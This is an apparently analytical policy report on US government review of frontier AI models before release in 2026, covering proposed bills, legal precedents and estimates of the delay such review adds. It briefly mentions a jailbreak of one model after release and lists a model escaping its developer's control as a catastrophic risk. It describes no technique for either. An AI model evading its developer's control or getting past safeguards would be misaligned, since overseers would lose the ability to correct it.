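The departments had until 1 August to finish the framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that, according to an official, they had done so. But on 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

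*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September large developers had read the framework, while developers of open-source models had largely been left out. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework, but CBS News reported on 10 September that it had still not been published.

A government has good reason to hide the test questions and what its intelligence agencies know about attacks, but much less reason to hide how long a review may last or how a company can request one. Small developers can't plan around a procedure they can't read, which gives larger rivals an advantage unrelated to safety.

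Secrecy also makes the review hard to follow after July. Unless a developer or an official discloses this information, outsiders cannot tell whether a later model went through the framework, how long officials had it or what they found.

### A licence without criteria

Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" on 18 June, a week before the request to OpenAI. The fullest early criticism came from Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same White House and co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies instead of models. He argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which he says does not represent OpenAI's views, that the order had really established involuntary approval before release.

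Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to be approved. CAISI's new director had lost his job within days, and its staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the crisis. Ball expected that, without a standard, officials would refuse any request to release a model as capable as Mythos. He also thought that developers could improve safeguards only by watching large numbers of people use a model, which a closed preview prevents.

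Ball's prediction turned out too pessimistic. Officials approved Fable 5 on 30 June and GPT-5.6 a week later. His complaint about criteria still holds, because neither approval came with a published standard that the next company could try to meet. Ball also called the government's security concerns serious and blamed people who had spent the previous year playing them down.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that often opposes the administration, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the president took control of the standards for new models, who could use them early and when the public could have them, all without clear authority from Congress. It worries most that a president could show favouritism, for example by giving one party's national committee early access before an election, or by holding back one company's model while letting a competitor in which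 his family had invested go ahead.

These abuses are hypothetical, and the think tank concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. It wants Congress to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic made a similar request on the night of the suspension, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

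In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that security review before release is reasonable and asks how anyone could hold the reviewers accountable. The table lists her questions alongside what the order's text provides.

| De Mooy's question | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Cyber capability above a classified threshold, as judged by the NSA's director |
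| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days before partners get the model; nothing about the stage after that or about expiry |
| Who gets early access, and by what criteria? | Government and developer choose together; no criteria |
| What can a developer do if it disagrees? | No appeal, and no right to enforce the order in court |
| What will the public learn, and when? | No duty to publish anything |

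She proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model by default. Officials who wanted more time would have to name their legal authority and state their reasons. Every review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

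De Mooy argues, sensibly, that the government could publish thresholds without revealing secrets. For decades, export rules have stated how strong an encryption product must be before it needs a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. An AI regulator could likewise publish rough criteria for when developers should expect a review, and keep the detailed tests secret. A model's hacking ability is harder to measure than the length of an encryption key, but rough criteria would still be better than none. Instead, De Mooy writes, the administration reportedly told CAISI within days of the order to stop publishing its model assessments.

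### The Accord and the task force

The administration then turned its attention from individual models to the companies that make them. On 29 September the president and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company promises internal controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all of these. The Accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law.

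The same day, the president ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the Treasury Secretary, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do. At its first meeting it adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence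 Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative website RedState.

Explaining the aim in October, Clayton said that the public wants to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product breaks into a website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force is considering making companies report incidents. Clayton also wants the government to be informed at each step without "holding people back", a goal that suits a notice requirement much better than a long testing period.

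On 3 December the task force met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists these deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards and will aim for its board committee to meet to review compliance. The list does not include publishing the June framework.

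The Accord's four promises resemble the conditions of a developer licence, but there is no licence to revoke if a company breaks them. They cover the company's controls, staff and board, which Ball and Ramakrishnan thought the law should supervise. The company also hires its own auditor, so the auditor may depend on it much as private testers depend on developers for access. None of the promises includes a waiting period or a government test before release.

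### What a legislature could learn from the summer

Officials and developers settled each dispute in less than three weeks, which suggests that a 30-day period could leave time for at least some repairs. But much of the speed may have come from pressure. Anthropic had lost its best product, and the government had reason to fear that a long ban would damage confidence in the whole industry. A routine filing would get less attention from cabinet secretaries.

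A voluntary review can also become compulsory in practice if the government holds a severe power in reserve. This may be worse for a company than a formal licence, because a licence with a fixed waiting period would let it tell customers the release date. When OpenAI opened its preview on 26 June, it could tell them only that general release would come in the following weeks.

Neither case shows whether 30 days of government testing would find what companies miss. Fable 5 came out a week after the order, and GPT-5.6 became public more than three weeks before the framework was due. The order covers only cyber capability, so the summer also provides no evidence about reviews for biological or other risks. The sample is only two companies, one of which was already in a bitter dispute with the government.

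The Fable 5 case is more informative about what happens after release. Weeks of testing by several governments and companies did not prevent the jailbreak, and the Commerce Department then had no suitable way to respond. It used its export powers to require a licence for foreign users, which in practice shut out everybody. A regulator with authority over the developer could have ordered Anthropic to block the jailbreak technique within a few days while keeping the model available.

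Officials never invited public comment, so the episode does not show how well a comment period would work. The closest equivalent was the open letter from the cybersecurity experts, which arrived after the models had gone offline. The experts agreed with Anthropic that other public models could find the same flaws, a factual claim that outsiders can check without privileged access. Officials could have asked a few of them about it on the Friday afternoon before sending their own letter to Anthropic.

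## Who can stop a release when the period ends

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic had no end date, and no judge saw it before it took effect. A law with a waiting period must specify who can stop a release and what happens if nobody acts by the last day.

Under the weakest rule, the developer may release its model regardless of what the testers found. Under a stronger rule, it may do so unless the regulator issues a stay. A court order can block a release for longer than a stay, but the regulator must first persuade a judge. Under the strictest rule, the developer may not release the model until the regulator approves it, which makes the scheme a model licence.

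### One test result, four endings

Suppose that on day 27 of the wait for Tarnbrook's March model, testers report that it can guide beginners past a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. The model succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 20 per cent. Tarnbrook thinks the testers misjudged two of the three successes.

If the law requires only disclosure, Tarnbrook can publish the result with its reply and release the model on day 30. The regulator can report frankly because no launch depends on its wording, but it may put little effort into a report that nobody has to act on. A false alarm causes Tarnbrook some embarrassment, but if the alarm is right, the public bears the harm, and lawsuits can at best compensate people for it afterwards.

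If the regulator can issue a stay, an official has three days to sign one. Doing nothing counts as consent, so an overworked regulator will let many models through. A nervous regulator may issue a stay whenever it is in doubt, since the delay doesn't hurt its officials. A legislature can limit this by requiring a written finding of a specific danger and capping the length of a stay, so that a false alarm delays Tarnbrook by only a few weeks.

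If only a court can stop the release, the regulator needs evidence that will survive cross-examination. Its lawyers will start collecting evidence early and drop weak cases. This protects developers from an official's hunches, but it also allows a dangerous model to be released when the evidence against it is real but thin, as 3 successes in 40 attempts may well be.

If Tarnbrook needs approval, it must wait until officials are satisfied. Officials have a reason to delay, because they will be held responsible if a model they approve later helps to kill people, while few people notice when a useful product arrives late. Economists have long criticized drug approval for this reason. Unfinished paperwork also delays the product, as it has delayed new chemicals since 2016.

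Suppose a 20-day stay would cost Tarnbrook and its customers $10 million a day, and would let the company remove a flaw that could cause $10 billion in damage. The stay would cost $200 million in total, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 2 per cent. Nobody will know the chance that precisely on day 27. If the evidence is inconclusive, the regulator loses under a court rule and the developer loses under an approval rule, so the law has to specify which rule applies.

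A legislature could reasonably allow a hosted model to be released if the regulator hasn't objected by the end of the period, but require explicit approval for open weights because nobody can recall them after release.

### How merger review ends

American merger law combines a fixed waiting period with a decision by a judge. Before 1976, the government often learned of a merger only after the companies had combined. In one case, it spent 17 years in court undoing El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of another pipeline company. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which makes companies report large mergers in advance.

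Both companies in a proposed merger file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and one of the two agencies takes the case. The companies must then usually wait 30 days. If the agency sees no problem, it can end the wait early at the companies' request. If it does nothing, they may merge when the period expires. A buyer that expects trouble can withdraw its filing and refile, which gives the agency another 30 days and may spare the companies a much longer investigation.

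An agency with serious doubts about a merger issues a "second request" for documents and data, as happens with only about 2 or 3 per cent of reported mergers in a typical year. The request extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. Gathering the documents often takes months, and the companies commonly agree to give officials more time, so a full investigation can last most of a year.

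When the investigation ends, the agency still can't block the merger by itself. It has to ask a federal judge for an injunction, and if it doesn't, the companies may go ahead. Many companies abandon a deal once the agency sues because they don't want to wait for a trial, so the threat of a lawsuit is powerful even when the outcome is uncertain.

Regulators can still challenge a merger after the waiting period ends. The FTC reviewed Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and took no action, then sued over it in 2020 and lost in November 2025. An AI regulator would need the same freedom to review a model again after its waiting period.

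Merger filings are confidential, and the public gets no comment period on them. But if the Justice Department sues and then settles, it must publish the settlement and take comments for 60 days before a judge can approve it. People comment on a specific remedy, much as they comment on a single proposed condition under the FAA's practice.

The initial 30-day waiting period in merger review would transfer well to AI. Early termination would allow a harmless model to be released within a week, but officials need to be required to use it. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department suspended early termination in February 2021, when filings were piling up, and didn't resume it until 2025.

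The second request used in merger review would work poorly for AI models, because the delay it causes depends on how much the agency asks for. A merger can usually still go ahead after a year's wait, but a frontier model may be obsolete by then. A better rule for AI would allow one extension of fixed length, during which the regulator could ask only for material related to the danger it had named.

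Judges also have more guidance in merger cases. The legal test is whether the deal may substantially lessen competition, and courts have been interpreting that test for a century. No court has yet decided how much help with a virus makes a model too dangerous to release. Some of the evidence might also be classified.

### A prohibition after 90 days

The clearest federal attempt to combine a deadline with a government veto was the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a US Senate bill from the end of 2024 that never became law. It would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Anyone seeking to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results with a written notice.

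The head of the office could then open a review, and had 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it. The review covered biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological and cyber risks. If the developer had not reduced these risks enough, the office could prohibit deployment but had to explain why. Anyone who knowingly defied the prohibition faced up to ten years in prison.

The bill did not license developers. It also did not expressly ban deploying a model during the review, although it let the Secretary of Commerce set timelines by regulation. A developer could arguably have filed its notice and released the model the next day. In a law with a waiting period, one sentence barring release until the period ends would close this gap.

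A developer that lost could ask for another review, which the office had to finish within 90 days, and could appeal to the Secretary, who also had 90 days. With five days for each notice of results, a developer that took every step in turn could have waited about 280 days after its first notice was accepted, by which time it might well have had a newer model to file.

Another 2024 plan, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation*, would have required approval. It also proposed emergency powers and a dedicated government office. According to *The Dawn of Regulation*, a summary of the text, developers would have needed permits to develop, deploy or use frontier systems, with stricter criteria for systems of "extremely high" concern. Officials called AI judges, who hear cases about AI, would have handled applications, and an appeals board would have reviewed their decisions. The Center for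 AI Policy later offered lawmakers a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025.

### OpenAI's compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release. CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also have to publish the findings and its response to them.

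The law would set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wants the requirement to start only when CAISI has enough technical capacity. It also wants clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new test, so that small updates can be released without one.

Khan (2026), in an Institute for Security and Technology commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that a test nobody can fail is closer to advice than to a condition for release. Disclosure does not prevent a release that the evaluator warned against, and liability comes after the damage. The missed-deadline rule makes this worse, because the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests matching CAISI's budget to the number of models, or giving it a limited extension when it runs late.

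An extension is the better choice if Congress can fix its length in advance, because budgets are hard to match to a workload that changes when two companies release models in the same week. But the agency should not get an extension simply because it is always late, or the deadline would not limit how long it takes. Congress could allow CAISI only one extension per model and require it to report each one.

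### Anthropic's menu and its draft bill

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which argues that governments should have some way to block or deter models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. One of the designs it offers would let an agency act only if it found a specific violation, such as a missing system card or a determination by the developer or an independent evaluator that the model poses a significant catastrophic risk.

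The listed violations include giving the evaluator too little time or access for a proper assessment. This would have mattered to Apollo, which declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it needed more time. Anthropic's framework doesn't set a number of days, so the agency would have to decide case by case how much time is enough.

Possible remedies range from fines to a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could also restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, a legislature could require the agency to seek these remedies in court. If the danger were imminent, the agency could act before going to court, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

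Anthropic later turned these ideas into a draft bill and circulated it in Congress, and the press obtained it in October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act to block a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and large enough to count as catastrophic under California's SB 53 (over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion). It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

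Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, AI companies could pay the evaluators directly if the payment did not depend on the result. No federal agency other than the department could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use.

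Much would depend on the word "imminent." Evidence from before a release usually concerns what somebody might do with a model later, and a judge could find that risk foreseeable without finding it imminent. The June order against Fable 5 would probably have failed this test on the public evidence, since weaker models could find the same software flaws. A judge might also allow the release of a model that could guide a beginner to a dangerous virus, if nobody could point to a person about to use it that way.

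*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates attacked the draft for making a dangerous model harder to stop. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* also quotes him calling the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

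The draft would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Anthropic also complained to lawmakers that this wording was not precise enough, and said it would rewrite it. In June, Anthropic had argued that Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the best measures in Anthropic's framework.

### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks

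The US Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would instead license the organisations that check developers. To get a licence, a verification organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for assessing risk.

The verifying organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be insufficiently safe. It would keep the licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives the organisation a reason to be strict that an auditor looking for repeat business may lack. It could also make verifying organisations refuse to verify any model whose risks they can't measure well.

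Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would face these licensed assessments. Assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a far more political judgement than whether a safeguard works, because they must weigh a benefit such as faster medical research against a small chance of mass death.

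The FRONTIER Act handles the trigger better than the state laws do. Its definition of a substantial modification includes publishing a model's weights, adding a feature or enabling a new kind of fine-tuning, if the change calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would write the detailed criteria through notice-and-comment rulemaking within 180 days of enactment, far less than the four-year average in GAO's sample.

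Obernolte and Trahan had released an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. It included incident reporting, and Khan reads it as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects expert staff, rather than computing power, to be the scarcest resource at that level of funding.

In September three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the bill would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer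 was taking reasonable steps.

The Senate plan and Anthropic's draft differ on who has to go to court. Under the Senate plan, the company has to sue, and the model stays off the market in the meantime unless a judge intervenes. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to sue, and the model stays available until the government wins at least a temporary order. Because a model may be out of date in six months, who has to sue may matter more than the legal standard.

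The table compares the proposals. A dash marks a point that a proposal's published outline or press accounts leave open.

| Proposal | Who needs a licence | Trigger | Days | Public comment | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Nobody | Deploying a model above 10^26 operations | 90, from acceptance of the notice | None on single models | Release unless the office prohibits it |
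| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | The developer, through permits | Developing, deploying or using a frontier system | – | – | No release without a permit |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Nobody; CAISI would certify assessors | Public release of the most capable models | A deadline for Congress to set | None; the developer publishes the findings | Release whatever the result |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Possibly evaluators | Models of large developers | No fixed wait | On who is covered, through a yearly review | Several options, including a court order |
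| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Nobody; evaluators register | Imminent risk above a stated level of harm | 72 hours for an evaluator to report | – | Release unless a court forbids it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Verification organisations | Large developers; new criteria for modified models | Yearly audit | On the general rules | Critics think it easier to block a model than under Anthropic's draft |
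| Senate draft, September 2026 | – | The most advanced models | – | – | The government may block; the company may sue |

Only the Center for AI Policy's plan clearly requires developers to hold a licence, and it also requires approval. No later proposal combines a developer licence with a fixed wait before each release.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Democrats then won both houses of the next Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House.

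No proposal in the table had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will probably have to reintroduce it.

Many Democrats want to move quickly, and Cruz hopes for a bipartisan agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. But the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore treats the scope and timing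 of any law as uncertain.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

The First Amendment makes it very hard for an American government to stop speech in advance. Courts presume that an order to do so, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. National security can occasionally justify a restraint. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

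Courts have not settled whether these rules cover a frontier model. The nearest precedents concern computer programs. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician needed a federal export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. An appeals court treated the code as expression and struck down the export rules, partly because they gave officials wide discretion and set no firm deadline. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before a final decision.

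In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against a website that offered a program for decrypting DVDs. It agreed that code can be speech but allowed the government to regulate what the code does. A regulator would rely on this case to argue that it was restricting a machine's ability to design weapons, and that people remained free to express any idea about weapons.

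Model weights are less like ordinary speech than source code is, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation, though researchers do exchange and study them. For a hosted model, the speech argument is about the model's answers. A developer can argue that it chooses how the model responds, somewhat as an editor chooses articles. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a case.

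A law that requires testing whether a model helps with biological weapons also requires examining the content of its answers, which weakens the claim that the law concerns only function. Courts could well accept the law anyway where it covers instructions that let an amateur cause mass death. They would be much less likely to accept a law that let officials hold back a model for giving misleading answers about politics.

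### A short wait and a quick judge

The best-known rules for government review before publication come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, although the state agreed that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set out requirements for film licensing. To suppress a film, the censor must go to court and prove its case. The censor can block the film before the court's ruling only for a short, fixed time, and the court must decide promptly.

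Later cases suggest what "short" means. In 1968 the Court struck down a Chicago film ordinance under which officials could take 50 to 57 days before going to court. In 1971 it upheld a customs law on obscene imports by reading into it limits of 14 days to start court proceedings and 60 days to finish them. In 2002 it let Chicago take up to 28 days to decide on permits for large park events without all the *Freedman* safeguards, because the permit rules did not depend on what anyone planned to say.

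If *Freedman* applied to AI models, a 30-day wait would be defensible, but a court might still strike it down. The 2024 bill's 90-day review would seem too long if regulations had barred release during it. The bill also set out no court procedure for developers, who would probably have had to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. A rule that required approval but set no deadline for it would be the most likely to be struck down.

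OpenAI's plan avoids a veto but still makes developers wait for a test, so it only partly avoids the prior-restraint question. Anthropic's option, a temporary order that lapses unless a court upholds it, is close to what *Freedman* requires. A legislature could adopt it without deciding whether models are speech. The law could, for example, give the regulator a 14-day stay in which to file a case and give the court 60 days to decide. This would add at most 74 days to the wait, unless the court extended the restraint during an appeal.

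### What a licence holder is owed

The Constitution also forbids the government from taking property without due process of law. A licence that someone already holds usually counts as property for this purpose. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend a driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver was likely to be liable.

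The government can sometimes act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer after a drug test on one of his horses. The Supreme Court allowed the immediate suspension but required a prompt hearing once the suspension took effect. An AI regulator could probably defend a short emergency stay in the same way if it had a credible test result and heard the developer within days.

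The Administrative Procedure Act also requires an agency, in normal cases, to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before suspending or withdrawing the licence. The Act makes exceptions for wilful violations and for cases in which public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. A regulator would often invoke safety, so a developer could not rely on this protection in the most important cases.

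A developer's right to release a new model under its licence depends on the statute's wording. If the law lets the developer release after 30 days unless officials find one of several listed dangers, the developer has a strong claim to a fair hearing on that finding. The claim is weaker if officials may refuse for any reason they think sufficient. Detailed criteria therefore limit the regulator's reasons for refusing and strengthen the developer's right to contest them.

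Secret evidence can make an order to stop a release hard to challenge. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) concerned a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered, on national security grounds, to sell wind-farm projects it had bought near a US Navy site. A federal appeals court held that the company should have been shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to answer it. By its own account, Anthropic received much less than that in June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order.

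### Too much power in one office

A body that could block the release of any frontier model would have great influence over a few very rich companies and the hundreds of millions of people who use their products. Officials might favour a friendly company, or hint that approval would come sooner if a model's answers were kinder to the president. The Supreme Court has condemned such informal pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), about a state commission that pressured booksellers, and in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), about a financial regulator. But a company may hesitate to sue an office that will judge its next model.

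The large companies could capture the regulator. Khan points out that CAISI would develop its methods with the developers and depend partly on their measurements, so the companies could shape the standard without writing it. New rivals would then have to pass tests suited to the incumbents. With a single regulator, one mistake, such as trusting a faulty test for biological risk, can also affect the oversight of every company.

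OpenAI proposes "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper." Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor for every release is a legitimate aim, but says OpenAI's plan removes the only binding way to stop a release. Several independent testers reduce the chance of a faulty result, but somebody still has to decide what to do when they find a danger and the developer disagrees.

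Supporters of licensing can reply that the government used this power in June without a licensing body. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the voluntary review as "backed by the threat of immediate imposition of export controls". A statute could at least divide the power among an agency that tests the model, a separate official who decides on a short stay, and a judge who decides on any longer stay. Anthropic's framework also suggests holding equally capable models to the same standards and giving developers a fast route to court.

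Judicial review protects fairly well against favouritism, because a judge can compare two companies' cases and ask why officials treated them differently. It is weaker against regulatory capture, because a judge will usually accept the regulator's tests, which the regulator may have learned from the industry. Publishing the test methods and letting outside scientists challenge them would do more to counter capture.

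Concentrated power can also do harm when an official refuses to use it. Anthropic's draft would make the Commerce Department the only agency able to ask a judge to stop a model, so a secretary could protect a favoured company by not asking. Congress could let a second agency or a state attorney general bring the case. The FRONTIER Act takes a small step in this direction by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and referrals.

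## How much delay a waiting period adds

A 30-day waiting period can delay a release by 30 days, by more, or not at all, depending largely on what the developer would have done in those weeks anyway. OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 to everyone when the government asked it to stagger the launch in June, so the full 13 days until the public launch were added delay. If OpenAI had still needed two weeks for its own tests, the same request might not have delayed the public launch at all.

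### The parts of the delay

Four quantities determine the added delay, all in days:

- W is the waiting period set by law.
- Q is the queue, the time between the day the developer is ready to file and the day the period starts.
- R is the time for repairs and retests that run past the end of the period.
- O is the overlap, the work the developer would have done before release anyway and can do during the wait.

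The added delay is then max(0, W + Q + R − O), which is never negative because a waiting period never brings a release forward.

Suppose Tarnbrook has finished training a model and still has 20 days of its own work to do before launch, such as final tests and preparing its servers. In a smooth review, there is no queue and nothing to repair. In a troubled one, officials take five days to accept the release notice, and testers report a flaw at the very end that takes ten days to repair and retest. A comment stage takes 21 days, with 14 for the public to write and seven for officials to read. The table illustrates the added delay in days, which would differ under other assumptions.

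| Waiting period | Smooth review | Troubled review | Smooth, with comments alongside testing | Smooth, with comments after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 | 9 | 1 | 15 |
| 30 days | 10 | 25 | 10 | 31 |
| 90 days | 70 | 85 | 70 | 91 |

Under the same statute, a troubled 30-day review adds two and a half times as much delay as a smooth one. A comment stage adds no further delay if it runs alongside a testing period of 30 days or more. If it starts only after testing ends, it adds 15 days to the delay from a 14-day testing period and three weeks to the delay from the longer ones. Those three weeks roughly triple the delay from a smooth 30-day period.

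The troubled case probably overstates the delay from the 90-day period. Testers with ready-made tests would find most flaws in the first month, and Tarnbrook could repair them before the period ended. R would then be zero and the delay 75 days.

The overlap is the easiest quantity to lose through careless drafting. If the release notice must contain the developer's final test results, Tarnbrook has to finish its 20 days of work before it can file. O falls to zero, and the smooth 30-day review adds 30 days instead of 10. A rule that accepts interim results and lets the developer submit the rest during the period would save Tarnbrook as much time as cutting the period from 30 days to 10.

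Developers would also learn to plan around a fixed period. They could handle contracts, translations and staff training during the wait, so the first few releases under a new law would probably have the longest delays. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, already advises developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release plans, and warns customers to prepare for possible delays.

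### A new model every eight weeks

A waiting period of a given length matters more in an industry that replaces its products quickly. OpenAI's releases over nine months illustrate the pace. The first four dates come from a table by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Model | Release | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
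| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |

The five intervals add up to 266 days, an average of about 53. Leaving out GPT-5.3 Codex as a specialised programming model raises the average to 66.5 days.

The average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays, a result from queueing theory known as Little's law. At OpenAI's pace of one model every 53 days, a 14-day waiting period would leave an average of 0.26 of its models pending, a 30-day period 0.56 and a 90-day period 1.7.

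Reviews of one developer's models overlap whenever the period is longer than the gap between two filings. If OpenAI had filed on the dates in the table, a 30-day period would have caused only one overlap, lasting two days in March. With a 90-day period, every new review would have started before the previous one ended, and the regulator would have been reviewing three OpenAI models at once for about two weeks from late April. If five developers released models at this pace, an average of about three models would be under review with a 30-day period, and between eight and nine with a 90-day period. The 90-day period would require roughly three times the staff, unless the regulator did less work per day on each model.

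These figures hold if developers keep releasing models at the same rate. A long wait might lead them to combine several small improvements into one larger release, which would reduce the regulator's workload but make each model harder to compare with the last.

A wait before release does not by itself slow progress. If every model comes out 70 days late, the intervals between releases stay the same, and the public is always 70 days behind where it would have been. During the wait, the developer can use the finished model to build the next one.

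### Days converted into progress

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reports that the best models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, they gain about 1.2 points in 30 days and about 3.7 in 90 days.

Progress has recently been faster. The best score in December 2025 was just under 155, for a version of GPT-5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November 2026. At that rate, about 21 points a year, the best score would rise 1.7 points in 30 days and 5.2 in 90. This may overstate the lasting pace, because the November record was above the trend and Epoch changed its method slightly between the two dates.

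Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A 30-day delay equals about 25 per cent of that lag measured in days, or about 15 per cent measured in points. A 90-day delay equals roughly three quarters of the lag in days, or roughly half in points.

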